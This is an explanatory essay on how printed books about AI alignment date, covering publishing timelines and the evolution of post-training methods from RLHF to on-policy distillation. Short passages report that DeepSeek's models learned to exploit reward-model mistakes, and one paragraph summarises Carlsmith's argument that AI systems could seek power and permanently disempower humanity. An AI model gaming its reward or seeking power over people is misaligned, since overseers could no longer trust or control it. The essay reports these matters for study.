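# Print publishing and the pace of AI safety research: how books on alignment go out of date

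## What is being compared: printed books and alignment research

Printed books about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) take one to several years to write and produce, and the techniques they describe can change within months. How much this affects a book depends a good deal on what kind of book it is and when its author had to stop revising it.

### Alignment, from game-playing agents to language models

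Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. It is part of the wider field of AI safety, which also covers misuse and ordinary accidents. Some definitions of alignment go beyond intentions. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) adds human values, and *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) gives a reason for doing so: people can clearly intend something irrational or harmful. A system that did exactly what they intended would be aligned in the narrow sense but not in the broad one.

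Researchers who wrote about this problem in the 2010s usually had in mind a reinforcement learning agent, a program that tries actions, receives a numerical reward when they turn out well, and adjusts itself to collect more. The most prominent of these agents played games. In a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Toby Ord put AlphaGo and AlphaStar, DeepMind's programs for Go and StarCraft II, among the leading systems of five years earlier. Their training included nothing about what people care about, and nobody had a clear idea how to add it.

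By the time of Ord's talk, language models had become dominant. A language model first learns to predict the next chunk of text across trillions of words, which produces a model that continues text instead of answering questions. Post-training is the training that comes after this and shapes how the model behaves. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) shows the difference with the opening words "The president of the United States in 2006 was". A model without post-training supplies George W. Bush's name and then continues to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. A model with post-training stops after giving the name and the dates of Bush's two terms.

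Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known method of post-training. People compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer, and developers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict those preferences. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. The method suits goals such as helpfulness, which people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that it assumes the raters can recognise a good answer.

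Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks each answer directly, for example by comparing it with the known solution to a mathematics problem or by running tests on code. The model earns a reward only if the answer passes. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced and named the method, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made it popular with its R1 model, released about two months later, in January 2025.

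Research on language models overlaps with the earlier work on game-playing agents. Researchers tried RLHF on Atari games in 2017, two years before anyone applied it to a language model, and Lambert gives "agentic training", which means teaching language models to carry out long tasks by themselves, as the main theme of 2026. A chapter about reinforcement-learning agents from 2014 or 2019 may therefore be less obsolete now than it looked in 2023.

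### Three kinds of book, and the eight followed here

A trade book is a book for general readers, sold through ordinary bookshops. Its author wants to explain something or persuade people, and its publisher usually expects most sales to come in the first year or two, although a few titles sell for decades.

An academic monograph is one scholar's extended argument, written for other specialists and bought largely by libraries. Its author hopes people will still cite it in ten or twenty years. An academic collection has the same readers but contains chapters by many authors. It cannot be published until the last chapter arrives, so the chapters submitted first are the oldest when it comes out.

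A textbook is meant to teach people a subject well enough to pass an exam or do the work. It needs to last as long as the courses that use it, and courses change slowly. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026), the report of a workshop for computing teachers, contrasts the years a curriculum revision takes with the months in which assignments stop working. One facilitator guessed that anything designed to resist AI lasts about a semester. *A Framework for institutional change in the age of AI* (2026) treats stable teaching materials as a good investment for much the same reason, and warns that findings about particular AI tools may be obsolete before they are published. A textbook author in this field has to write a lasting book about material that keeps changing.

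Eight books recur throughout.

- *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is about how machines might come to exceed human intelligence and why that could be fatal to humanity. The Center for AI Safety, in *Why “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” matters*, credits it with launching modern concern about AI safety.
- *Human Compatible* (2019) is by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In The Roots of Progress' summary of *Human Compatible*, his proposal is to build machines whose purpose is to achieve human goals and which stay uncertain what those goals are, so that they ask, defer and let people switch them off.
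- *The Precipice* (2020) is Ord's survey of the risks that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He puts the chance of such a catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, a figure that Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, in its review of *The Precipice*, places at the head of his argument.
- *The Alignment Problem* (2020), by the science writer Brian Christian, is a history of machine-learning systems that learned the wrong thing and of the researchers who tried to do better. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What are some good books about AI safety*, recommends it to readers with some interest in machine learning.
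- *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (4th edition, 2020), by Russell and Peter Norvig, is a university textbook covering the whole of AI, in which safety takes up a small part.
- *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024) is a textbook by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, for students and practitioners new to the subject.
- *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argue that building artificial superintelligence would lead to human extinction.
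- *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), by Nathan Lambert, who has led post-training at the Allen Institute for AI, is a technical guide for people who mean to do this work. The publisher's page, Manning's *Nathan Lambert*, gives its date as July 2026 and its length as 312 pages.

Five of these are trade books and three are textbooks, though *Superintelligence* is hard to classify. It came from a university press and is as dense as a monograph, but it found general readers, and they are the ones who still read it. Russell appears twice, with a trade book and a textbook published only a year apart, so we can compare how one author's treatment of the same subject ages in two formats.

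### Text lock

Text lock is the date after which an author can no longer make substantial changes to a book before printing. At the start of his talk, Ord said that although *The Precipice* was almost four years old, he was looking back over about five years of change, because the text "has to be locked down a long time earlier". Covid emerged in late 2019, when Ord could no longer alter the book, and hit Britain and the United States hard in March 2020, just as the book came out. Its long discussion of pandemics was therefore written before Covid.

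The publication date is when the book went on sale. The lock limits what its author could have known, so only the lock helps a reader judge whether a passage was wrong when written or has become wrong since. For example, a book on language models with a lock in October 2022 and a publication date of March 2023 would have been written before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, even though its copyright page would place it after the release.

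Subtracting a standard year from the publication date does not reliably give the date when a book's content was locked. In spring 2026, Lambert reported in *What I've been building*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, that content edits were over and that the book would go to the printer in about two months, so his lock fell only a few months before publication. Even after that, he added a section about on-policy distillation, a technique in which a stronger model grades what a weaker one writes. He later mentioned this last-minute addition in another Interconnects post, *5 useful things you'll learn in my new post-training textbook (shipping now!)*. Publishers do not normally print the lock date, so for most books one has to reconstruct it from remarks like these. The lock date is also only the latest possible date for the content, since an author may have last revised a given chapter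 a year earlier.

### Four ways a passage dates

Some passages go out of date because events refute them. Ord had written that humanity would unite and put its quarrels aside in the face of a clear and present danger, such as an asteroid visibly on course for the Earth. Covid was the nearest thing to a test. Ord said in 2024 that there was some unity at first, but that the response then split along the usual national and political lines. He concluded that the world gets a few months of cooperation and should make use of them. Ord took this as a correction to his original claim, and he is best placed to say what he meant by it, though a defender of the claim could reply that a virus is a different kind of danger from an asteroid.

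Other passages remain accurate but describe methods that have since been replaced. In 2022 OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, set the pattern for post-training in three steps: train the model on example answers, build a reward model from human comparisons, then apply reinforcement learning. Lambert describes this recipe as the standard one "for a few years". In November 2024 Lambert and colleagues were already treating it as early work and contrasting it with recipes that used several rounds of training and mixed human and machine-generated data. A 2022 textbook account of the three steps would contain no errors, but a reader who followed it today would probably end up with a working assistant that compares badly with current ones.

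A third kind of failure is omission, which is hard for readers to notice. Tool use, in which a language model calls outside programs such as a search engine or a calculator, is an example. According to the changelog on the website for Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he started the book in May 2024, finished a first complete version in April 2025, and added a chapter on tool use only that July. A printed edition of the April version would have lacked that chapter. By March 2026 he was describing language models as becoming "tool-use native".

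A passage or a whole book can also come to give a topic the wrong weight, even if every statement in it still holds up. The clearest example is the title of Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which he conceded in his launch post was "a little outdated" on the day the book shipped. He also hinted at arguments over the title during the publishing process. The book's abstract shows a similar shift. In the April version, Lambert (2025) promised to cover the popular algorithms and future frontiers of RLHF. The abstract on the website in July 2026 presents RLHF as the core around which a "broader suite of post-training techniques" has grown.

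Lambert, who works on these methods, thinks that RLHF has not gone away but now develops more slowly and gets less of the industry's attention. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) gives it a larger role, calling it the foundational technique of the current era, in use at all the leading laboratories. But some of that paper's evidence is dated, since one footnote quotes Google on improving Bard, a chatbot that Google renamed in early 2024. Lambert's view therefore seems the better guide to how many pages RLHF deserves. Giving a topic too much or too little space is also the hardest kind of error to repair. An author can correct a false sentence or add a missing chapter, but has no single sentence to change when the balance of the whole book is off.

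How much each failure matters depends on what the author wanted from the reader. An author who writes to persuade needs the reader to accept a conclusion, and uses the details to support it. At the end of his talk, after reviewing five years of changes, some of them large, Ord kept his estimates for the next hundred years at 1 in 10 for unaligned AI and 1 in 30 for pandemics. He said he had rounded them so heavily that none had moved far enough to change. This may mean that the argument was robust, or that the estimates were too coarse to reflect most changes. Either way, the thesis outlasted many of its details. A book like that would fail if a premise essential to its conclusion proved false or, less fairly, if a dated example early on gave a sceptical reader an excuse to stop.

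Someone learning to train models will do what the chapter describes, so a replaced method can mean weeks of wasted work, and a missing one can leave them unable to understand current papers. Outright refutation is rarer because a technical guide contains few predictions. An Interconnects post estimates that a research result takes three to nine months to travel from paper to leading model, but in the same post Lambert says that much of the industry rests on core techniques that have changed little in the last few years, and that most of his book consists of intuitions and history. In March he had told an audience that post-training was changing faster than maybe ever before. Both statements can be true if the mathematics of the main algorithms has stayed the same while the recipes built on them have kept changing. In that case, the chapters of a single textbook will age at very different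 speeds.

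## How a manuscript becomes a printed book, and how long each step takes

The chapters of a textbook may go out of date at different speeds, but they all stop changing at the text lock. On publication day, the text is already at least as old as the time since the lock. Production time, the interval between the publisher's acceptance of the final manuscript and publication, is usually longer than that, because authors can still revise during the first part of production. A delay after the lock always makes the text older at publication, but a delay before it may not, because the author can use the time to revise.

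### Contract, writing and peer review

Trade authors often sign a contract based on a proposal and write most of the book afterwards. The writing consultant Josh Bernoff, in *How to write books about fast-changing technology*, estimates that a traditional publisher takes 15 to 18 months from signing the deal to publishing the book. Bernoff offers authors his services as a fast editor, so he has some interest in making the traditional route look slow. But the independent publisher Collective Ink quotes its authors a similar figure, about 14 months from contract to publication. Those 14 months start from a finished manuscript, so they include no writing time, and consist of four months of production and ten months of selling.

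The author can change anything in the manuscript until handing it over, so a long writing period makes the book out of date only if the author never goes back to the chapters written first. Someone who spends two years on a book about language models and starts with the chapter on training methods will probably have to rewrite that chapter before submitting the manuscript.

Academic presses add two steps before they accept a manuscript. First, the press sends it to outside specialists for peer review. This takes three to six months, according to *How long does it take to peer review and publish a book?* from the Association of University Presses (AUPresses), and longer if the manuscript needs revisions and a second round. Then the press's editorial board must approve the project, which can take up to a few months because some boards meet rarely. AUPresses tells authors to expect at least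 six months between submitting a manuscript for review and the start of production, and a year and a half before they have a finished book. A first-time author just starting to approach presses should expect two to four years in all.

Authors can still update the manuscript during these months, while they revise it in response to the reviewers' reports. But the reviewers and the board are approving a particular manuscript, so an author who replaced a third of it at this stage might well have to go through review again.

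### Copy-editing, proofs and printing

Production begins once the press has accepted the manuscript, and publishers' estimates of how long it takes are mostly close to a year. AUPresses gives a range of 8 to 18 months, depending on the press and the type of book, and in a separate answer, *How long does the production process take?*, says that many presses need nine months to a year. Princeton University Press, in *Production Editorial*, tells its authors to expect about a year. The University of Minnesota Press, in *The Production Process*, gives ten to twelve months from handover to bound book, though its plans for positioning a book in the market can change this. These figures are guidance for authors and are not presented as measured averages.

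The first step is copy-editing, in which a copy-editor checks the manuscript for grammar, spelling, clarity and consistency, then returns it to the author with queries. Princeton warns authors that their review of this edited file is the last opportunity for substantive changes, and Collective Ink charges at least £100 or $150 for changes made after that review. It is therefore the last stage at which an author writing about AI can count on adding developments since submission.

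Next a compositor sets the text into pages, called page proofs. Changes are harder after this, because an extra sentence can push lines onto the next page and make the index wrong. Princeton gives authors three to four weeks to read the proofs and lets them correct only typing mistakes and errors of fact. Authors who make more changes than their contract allows may have to pay for them. Collective Ink leaves authors out of this stage unless they have asked for an advance proof, and its typesetters ignore any corrected proofs that authors send in.

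Princeton's exception for errors of fact matters in a fast-moving field. If the manuscript says that no language model can do a certain kind of task, and a new model does it while the book is in proof, the author can presumably correct the sentence because it is now false. But if researchers introduce a better training method during that time, the description of the old method is still accurate, and the author can no longer add the page that the new one needs. The author also has little hope of adding a missing topic or shortening a chapter that is now too long for its importance.

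Authors can sometimes negotiate changes after typesetting. Manuscript Works' *What Happens At Your Publisher After Your Final Manuscript Is Approved* describes several problems its author found only at that stage, including badly formatted back matter, an outdated version of the book's only flowchart, and passages so repetitive that they looked like mistakes. Fixing them could have disrupted the page numbers and the index, so she asked to discuss solutions with the production editor by phone. Adding a section on a new technique would be a much larger change than these repairs.

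Indexing starts once the proofs are ready, because the index needs page numbers. The author or a professional indexer compiles it while the author reads the proofs. Princeton authors who use a professional receive a draft towards the end of the three or four weeks of proofreading, and Princeton advises them to book early because indexers' schedules fill up. The author can still choose which topics to index at this stage, but can no longer change what the book says about them.

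The press then sends the files to the printer, which returns a final proof. Princeton checks that proof in-house, without the author. Printing, binding and shipping to the warehouse can take months, depending on the print plan. UNC Press, the University of North Carolina's publisher, receives books from domestic printers within a few days of completion but allows another six weeks for books printed overseas.

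UNC Press converts the same files into an ebook while the printer is at work, so the ebook's text is no more current than the paper edition's. An ebook could in principle include later changes, since nobody has to print or ship it.

Princeton doesn't give a separate time for copy-editing, but typesetting, several weeks of proofs, corrections, printing and shipping all come after it. Production takes a year in total, so the text is probably locked about half a year before publication, or earlier if the books have to cross an ocean.

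### The selling period

A finished book may still wait a long time for commercial reasons. Collective Ink sets the publication date ten months after production ends. It says that chain bookshops set their budgets for new titles many months ahead and will not look at books due out sooner. The main trade catalogues each cover six months of titles, and publishers must supply the price, page count, cover and sales copy three months before that period. Sales representatives cannot start selling a book until they have this information.

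Printing hardly affects this schedule. Collective Ink makes the ebook two months before publication and prints the first copies six weeks before, typically only 130 to 200 across Britain and the United States. The text is therefore finished more than eight months before the publisher needs to print it. If an author had submitted a manuscript on post-training in September 2024, production would have ended in January 2025, the month in which DeepSeek released R1 and made RLVR popular. The book would have gone on sale that November with nothing about R1, unless the author had anticipated it.

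Other publishers start selling a book before editing is finished, or sell directly to readers. Manning was taking preorders for *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* in November 2025, according to Lambert's changelog, about five months before the final polish for print. *Help me launch Obsolete*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about a 2026 trade book on the AI industry, promised May delivery to readers who preordered directly from the publisher, OR Books, ahead of the wide release on 23 June. Distribution alone accounted for the later date, since the book already existed.

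Distribution can also give one book several publication dates. Interconnects announced that Lambert's book was shipping from Manning and from Amazon in the United States, but that Amazon in Britain would not have it until October. British customers who waited for Amazon would get the same text about three months later.

### The schedule of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares believed their subject was urgent and published with Little, Brown, a large American trade house, so their book is a good test of how fast traditional publishing can be.

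Writing took most of the time. MIRI's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* described 18 months of effort, mostly behind the scenes, which puts the start at about March 2024. Soares announced the book on 14 May 2025 in *Eliezer and I wrote a book* and said that he and Yudkowsky had been working on it for over a year. One commenter had read an early draft a year before the announcement. If that recollection is right, Soares and Yudkowsky had a draft within a few months of starting and spent the following year revising it. Another commenter, who had helped with the book, described a long process of cutting and simplifying the text for general readers. A third guessed that more than a hundred people had read it and commented.

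The book was nearly finished when it was announced. The best available evidence for when its text was locked is a reply to a comment about the Chinese translation, which said that the English text was still in its "final proofreading stages", so the translators had not begun. Soares wanted further endorsements by 30 May, in time to print them in or on the book, and gave mid-June for the first printing and mid-July for the second. The text was therefore locked sometime between mid-May and mid-June. The book went on sale three to four months later, on 16 September in the United States and two days after that in Britain, and the translations came out later still.

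A reader who had not followed AI closely since GPT-3 asked under the announcement why the book was being held back for four months if the authors thought the threat was imminent. He said he would read a digital copy that day if someone gave him one. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that nobody was holding it back and that this was about as fast as publishing goes. A more typical schedule, he said, would have taken another 3 to 20 months, which means the book would have come out between December 2025 and May 2027. He agreed that waiting until September had a real downside. But MIRI expected a much smaller audience if it published the book itself, and he thought the book had to reach people who would never hear about it from a friend on LessWrong, the forum where they were talking. For anyone who could not wait, he listed several free online introductions.

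Bensinger's comparison with the rest of the industry is plausible, since three or four months from final text to sale is far quicker than anything the university presses offer. Whether the book could have come out sooner depends on what counts as publishing it. A finished PDF, which was all the reader had asked for, could have gone out in June. Printed copies took longer and were arriving in the post by late August. Soares openly gave commercial reasons for the rest of the wait.

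Preorders count towards a book's first week of sales, which determines its place on the best-seller lists, and a high place brings in more readers. Early preorders also influence how many copies the publisher prints, which affects how much stock shops hold and how prominently they display it. So Soares asked people to order before the June and July printings, for a book they would not receive until September. The publisher had told the authors that 10,000 preorders would give them a good chance of making the list, and that 20,000 would be a big deal. An ebook released in June would have drawn many of the keenest buyers away from preordering and spread their purchases over the summer.

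Reviewers and journalists also need time. A bookseller's listing for Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) records notices on 1 July in Kirkus Reviews and on 21 July in Publishers Weekly, which booksellers and librarians use to decide what to stock. MIRI used the same months to build interest. In its July newsletter, it invited people who had preordered the book to an online conversation between Soares and the blogger Tim Urban on 10 August, and to a session with Yudkowsky and Soares in September. It also ran a competition to design advertisements. By release day, the New York Times had profiled Yudkowsky, The Atlantic had printed an edited excerpt from the second chapter, and The Guardian had listed the book among the biggest of the autumn.

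It is hard to know how much of this the publisher made possible. MIRI had its own publicist and what it called a healthy advertising budget, and the New York Times might have written about Yudkowsky anyway. Shelf space, notices in the trade press and a separate British edition, for which The Bodley Head bought the rights, would have been harder to get without an established publisher. In The Bookseller's report on the British deal, *The Bodley Head signs urgent AI call to action*, Yudkowsky defined success as a treaty that shuts down further escalation of AI capabilities worldwide, and added that sales would probably help.

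Self-publishing would have been faster. Bernoff has seen prolific authors write and publish a book in three months, using services that print each copy when someone orders it. He estimates that hybrid publishing, in which the author pays a company for professional editing and production, takes four to seven months and costs at least $20,000, compared with about $5,000 for some self-publishing services. He and Bensinger both think self-published books tend to have less impact, though neither gives figures. An academic who self-publishes also gives up peer review, which is much of the reason other scholars trust a monograph.

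Self-publishing could have brought Yudkowsky and Soares's book out in early summer instead of September, a modest gain. About 14 of their 18 months had passed before the book was announced, and they would have needed most of that time to write it, whoever the publisher was. An author facing Collective Ink's ten-month selling period, or a year of production at a university press, could save much more time by self-publishing.

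### Carlsmith's report and a four-year wait for print

At the slow end, the report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out six premises leading to a catastrophe by 2070: (1) people will be able to build AI systems that plan strategically; (2) they will have strong incentives to do so; (3) safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use; (4) some of the unsafe systems will seek power over people; (5) this will grow until humanity has permanently lost control; and (6) that loss would be an existential catastrophe. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gave each premise a rough probability and arrived at about 5% for all six together, an estimate he called highly unstable.

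He made the report public in April 2021. In May 2022 he added a note to the abstract saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. On 22 March 2023 he posted a version less than half as long, and Carlsmith (2023), in *[Linkpost] Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, described it as forthcoming in an Oxford University Press collection. That collection, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), came out in hardback on 2 September 2025, according to an Australian bookseller. The argument took about four years and five months to get from the first public version to print, including almost two and a half years after Carlsmith had shortened it for the book.

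The collection has an introduction and 30 other chapters, and it went through peer review. The dates alone do not show whether the contributors, the reviewers or the press took up most of the time.

The delay probably did less damage to Carlsmith's argument than to his estimate. He wrote in 2021 that his main arguments did not require the relevant systems to arrive within any particular period, so they could still hold after a few years' wait for publication. But his estimate more than doubled in 13 months. Online, he could add a sentence to the abstract to update it. If he had changed his mind again after the collection's lock, the printed chapter would have gone out with the old figure. The argument was free to read online throughout, so the people who waited until 2025 were those who rely on print or who wanted a peer-reviewed text to cite.

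### Dates for the eight books

We can date the lock to within a month or two for only two of the eight books, and both reached readers three to four months later. These two may have been unusually quick, since authors in a hurry are more likely to talk about their schedules. For *The Precipice*, Ord's remarks in his 2024 talk place the lock before late 2019 and suggest he had settled much of the text by early that year, about a year before publication.

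In the table, the lock date for Lambert's book is its final polish in April 2026, and the print date comes from a bookseller. The first chapters date from August 2024, almost two years before the paperback. "Not established" means that the public records consulted give no reliable date.

| Book | Text lock | First online text | In print | Lock to print |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* | Not established | Not established | 2014 | Not established |
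| *Human Compatible* | Not established | Not established | 2019 | Not established |
| *The Precipice* | Before Covid emerged in late 2019 | Not established | March 2020 | At least three months, perhaps about a year |
| *The Alignment Problem* | Not established | Not established | 2020 | Not established |
| *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, 4th edition | Not established | Not established | 2020 | Not established |
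| *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* | Not established | Not established | 2024 | Not established |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Mid-May to mid-June 2025 | Excerpt from chapter 2, shortly before publication | 16 September 2025 (US) | Three to four months |
| *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | About April 2026, with one later addition | August 2024 (first chapters) | 28 July 2026 | About three months |

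## How fast alignment techniques change, and what that does to a printed chapter

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and Lambert's textbook were published three or four months after their text was final. In most subjects that delay would go unnoticed, but in post-training it can be long enough for one company to publish a new method and another to start using it. Many new methods are small fixes to earlier ones, though, so a chapter that doesn't mention the latest methods may be less out of date than it looks.

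### From InstructGPT to on-policy distillation

The three-step recipe dates from March 2022, when *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI had trained InstructGPT. The researchers hired 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the model's outputs. The contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

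The last of the three steps used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017 that many later methods simplify or repair. The language model writes an answer, and the reward model scores it. Another network, the value model, estimates the expected score. The answer's advantage is its actual score minus the expected score. PPO makes the tokens (words or pieces of words) in an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

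Generating answers is slow, so developers usually update the model several times from one batch. After the first update, the model differs slightly from the one that generated the answers. PPO corrects for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Once a token's probability has moved far enough in the intended direction, the token stops contributing to the update. This is called clipping, and it keeps any one batch from changing the model too much.

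In December 2022, nine months after InstructGPT, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced a method that needed fewer human labels. In *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a model criticises its own harmful answers against about ten written principles and rewrites them, and developers train it on the rewritten versions. The model then compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and its choices help to train the reward model. The final reinforcement learning stage stayed the same, and people still supplied the labels for helpfulness. Bai and colleagues wrote that their method "partially replaces" RLHF.

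Five months later, in May 2023, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. RLHF looks for the model that earns the most reward without moving too far from its starting point, and mathematicians already had a formula for that ideal model given any reward. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged it to give the reward in terms of the model:

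reward = β × log(probability of the answer under the trained model ÷ its probability under the starting model) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Here β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting point. The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when two answers are compared. Developers can therefore train the model directly on pairs of answers that people have ranked. This method, direct preference optimization (DPO), has the same goal as RLHF but is much simpler.

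DPO replaced PPO in many openly published recipes. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) lists Llama 3, Meta's July 2024 model, among the models that used DPO. Timbers, who worked on post-training with Lambert at the Allen Institute for AI, said in Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* that DPO started to disappear from the leading recipes with DeepSeek R1. R1 was released 20 months after the DPO paper.

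PPO's value model is usually about as large as the language model itself, so running it takes a lot of memory and compute. In February 2024, nine months after DPO, *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang et al., 2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which removes the value model. The language model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage is the difference between its reward and the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers to a mathematics problem are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The fewer answers are right, the larger the advantage of each right one. GRPO kept the rest of PPO, including the clipping.

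RLVR followed nine months later, in November 2024. Lambert and colleagues used it as a last stage, after training on example answers and then DPO, so it added to the existing methods rather than replacing them. In the largest Tülu 3 model, DPO lowered the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 63.4 to 59.9, and RLVR then raised it to 67.3.

Two months later, in January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made reinforcement learning on checkable answers the main part of post-training. DeepSeek trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, using only GRPO and automatic checks, with no example answers. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek used no reward models for this reasoning training because it had found that a model trained heavily against a reward model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

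The finished R1 was more conventional. DeepSeek trained it on example answers, and used reward models for general questions in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final reinforcement learning stage. DeepSeek found that training against these reward models for longer could lead R1 to exploit them. Another DeepSeek model, instead of human raters, made the comparisons used to train the helpfulness reward model. A 2023 chapter on reward models would therefore describe a technique that R1 still used, but would overstate its importance and probably say that humans made the comparisons.

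In June 2025, five months after R1, the Chinese company MiniMax introduced CISPO, one of two repairs to GRPO that appeared that summer. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reported that clipping had discarded rare words such as "However" and "Wait", which often mark where the reasoning changes direction. CISPO limits the weight of these words, but the model still learns from them. In MiniMax's test, CISPO did as well as another variant of GRPO in half as many training steps.

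A month later, Alibaba's Qwen team criticised GRPO on different grounds. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) called GRPO's objective "ill-posed" because the reward applies to a whole answer while the correction for outdated samples applies to each token. They argued that this mismatch adds noise, which builds up over long answers and can ruin a training run. Their method, GSPO, uses one correction ratio for the whole answer. Both companies replaced part of GRPO in their own models and kept its comparison of answers within a group.

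Neither repair has clearly proved better. In December 2025, *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) reported that CISPO can make training unstable, but according to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), MiniMax was still using an adapted version the following May. An author finishing a chapter in late 2025 would have done best to explain both repairs without recommending either.

On-policy distillation has a longer history. In this method, a stronger model (the teacher) grades every token that a weaker one (the student) writes, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives one grade for the whole answer. In *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (June 2023), Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues tested the idea on small models and reported improvements 1.7 to 2.1 times as large as those from the usual forms of distillation.

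Alibaba used on-policy distillation for its Qwen3 models in May 2025. In October, three months after GSPO, Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* explained the method for a wider audience. It quotes Alibaba's figures for one model, which scored 67.6% on AIME after 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning and 74.4% after 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation. Distillation depends on having a good teacher model, so it does not make reinforcement learning unnecessary.

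In December 2025 the Chinese company Xiaomi combined the two in MiMo-V2-Flash. The company trained about six specialist teachers, then used on-policy distillation to merge their skills into one student. DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra used this multi-teacher version in 2026, but Lambert and Timbers name other leading models from that year that did not, including MAI-Thinking-1.

| Method | Made public | Months since previous row | Effect on earlier methods |
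|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's three steps | March 2022 | – | Set the pattern |
| Constitutional AI | December 2022 | 9 | Replaced human labels for harm, kept those for helpfulness |
| DPO | May 2023 | 5 | Replaced PPO in many open recipes, later faded |
| GRPO | February 2024 | 9 | Replaced PPO's value model |
| RLVR | November 2024 | 9 | Joined DPO as a later stage |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 2 | Made RLVR the main stage |
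| CISPO | June 2025 | 5 | Replaced GRPO's clipping at MiniMax |
| GSPO | July 2025 | 1 | Replaced GRPO's token-by-token ratios at Alibaba |
| On-policy distillation (first paper June 2023) | October 2025 | 3 | Joined reinforcement learning |
| Multi-teacher on-policy distillation | December 2025 | 2 | Replaced a single large reinforcement learning stage in some models |

The nine gaps average five months. The first four average eight months and the last five less than three, but some of this apparent acceleration is probably due to hindsight. The methods listed for 2022 and 2023 are the ones people still discuss, and nobody knows yet which of those from 2025 will be forgotten. If CISPO and GSPO are forgotten, the gap between R1 and the revival of on-policy distillation becomes nine months, the same as several of the earlier gaps.

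An author trying to keep up has a lot to read. In January 2026, Lambert's *RLHF Book status update* recommended 26 technical reports on reasoning models from the previous year, 12 of which had come out between 10 April and 16 June.

### Quick adoption and slow-moving foundations

In August 2026, Lambert estimated that a paper takes three to nine months to reach a leading model, but he gave no data. The methods above allow a rough check. Multi-teacher distillation fits the estimate, since DeepSeek V4 used it after four months and Nemotron 3 Ultra after six. GRPO also fits, since DeepSeek used it in its V2 model about three months after publishing the paper. But DPO took 14 months to reach Llama 3, and on-policy distillation took 23 to reach Qwen3. GSPO and CISPO had no delay, because Alibaba and MiniMax were already using them when they published the papers.

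The estimate seems reasonable for 2026 but too short for some earlier methods. It also leaves out most papers, which never reach a leading model. Adopting a method can be slow even for people who know it well. Ai2 fitted reasoning into its existing recipe and released its reasoning model, Olmo 3, about ten months after R1, which Timbers thought was a respectable pace.

Lambert also said that much of the industry relies on core techniques that have barely changed in the last few years. That is harder to reconcile with what he had written two months earlier. In June, he and Timbers said that the shape of a post-training recipe had changed more in the last year than in the previous three. He also said in Interconnects that nearly all the standard pieces of InstructGPT had been replaced in four years. Developers now use few human-written examples, models probably supply many of the preferences,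 and the reward model is no longer the main target of training.

Both August remarks come from a post announcing his book, and both help to sell it, since readers have more reason to learn to read research if adoption is quick and to buy a printed guide if the foundations are stable. But the technical papers mostly support his remarks, because they rearrange the parts much more than they change them.

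Shao and colleagues had already treated PPO, DPO and GRPO in 2024 as direct or simplified forms of reinforcement learning. PPO and its successors share a loop in which the model writes something, some process scores it, and training makes high-scoring text more likely. PPO gets the score from a reward model and compares it with a value model's estimate. GRPO compares the score with those of other answers. RLVR gets the score from a checking program, and on-policy distillation gets it from a teacher model.

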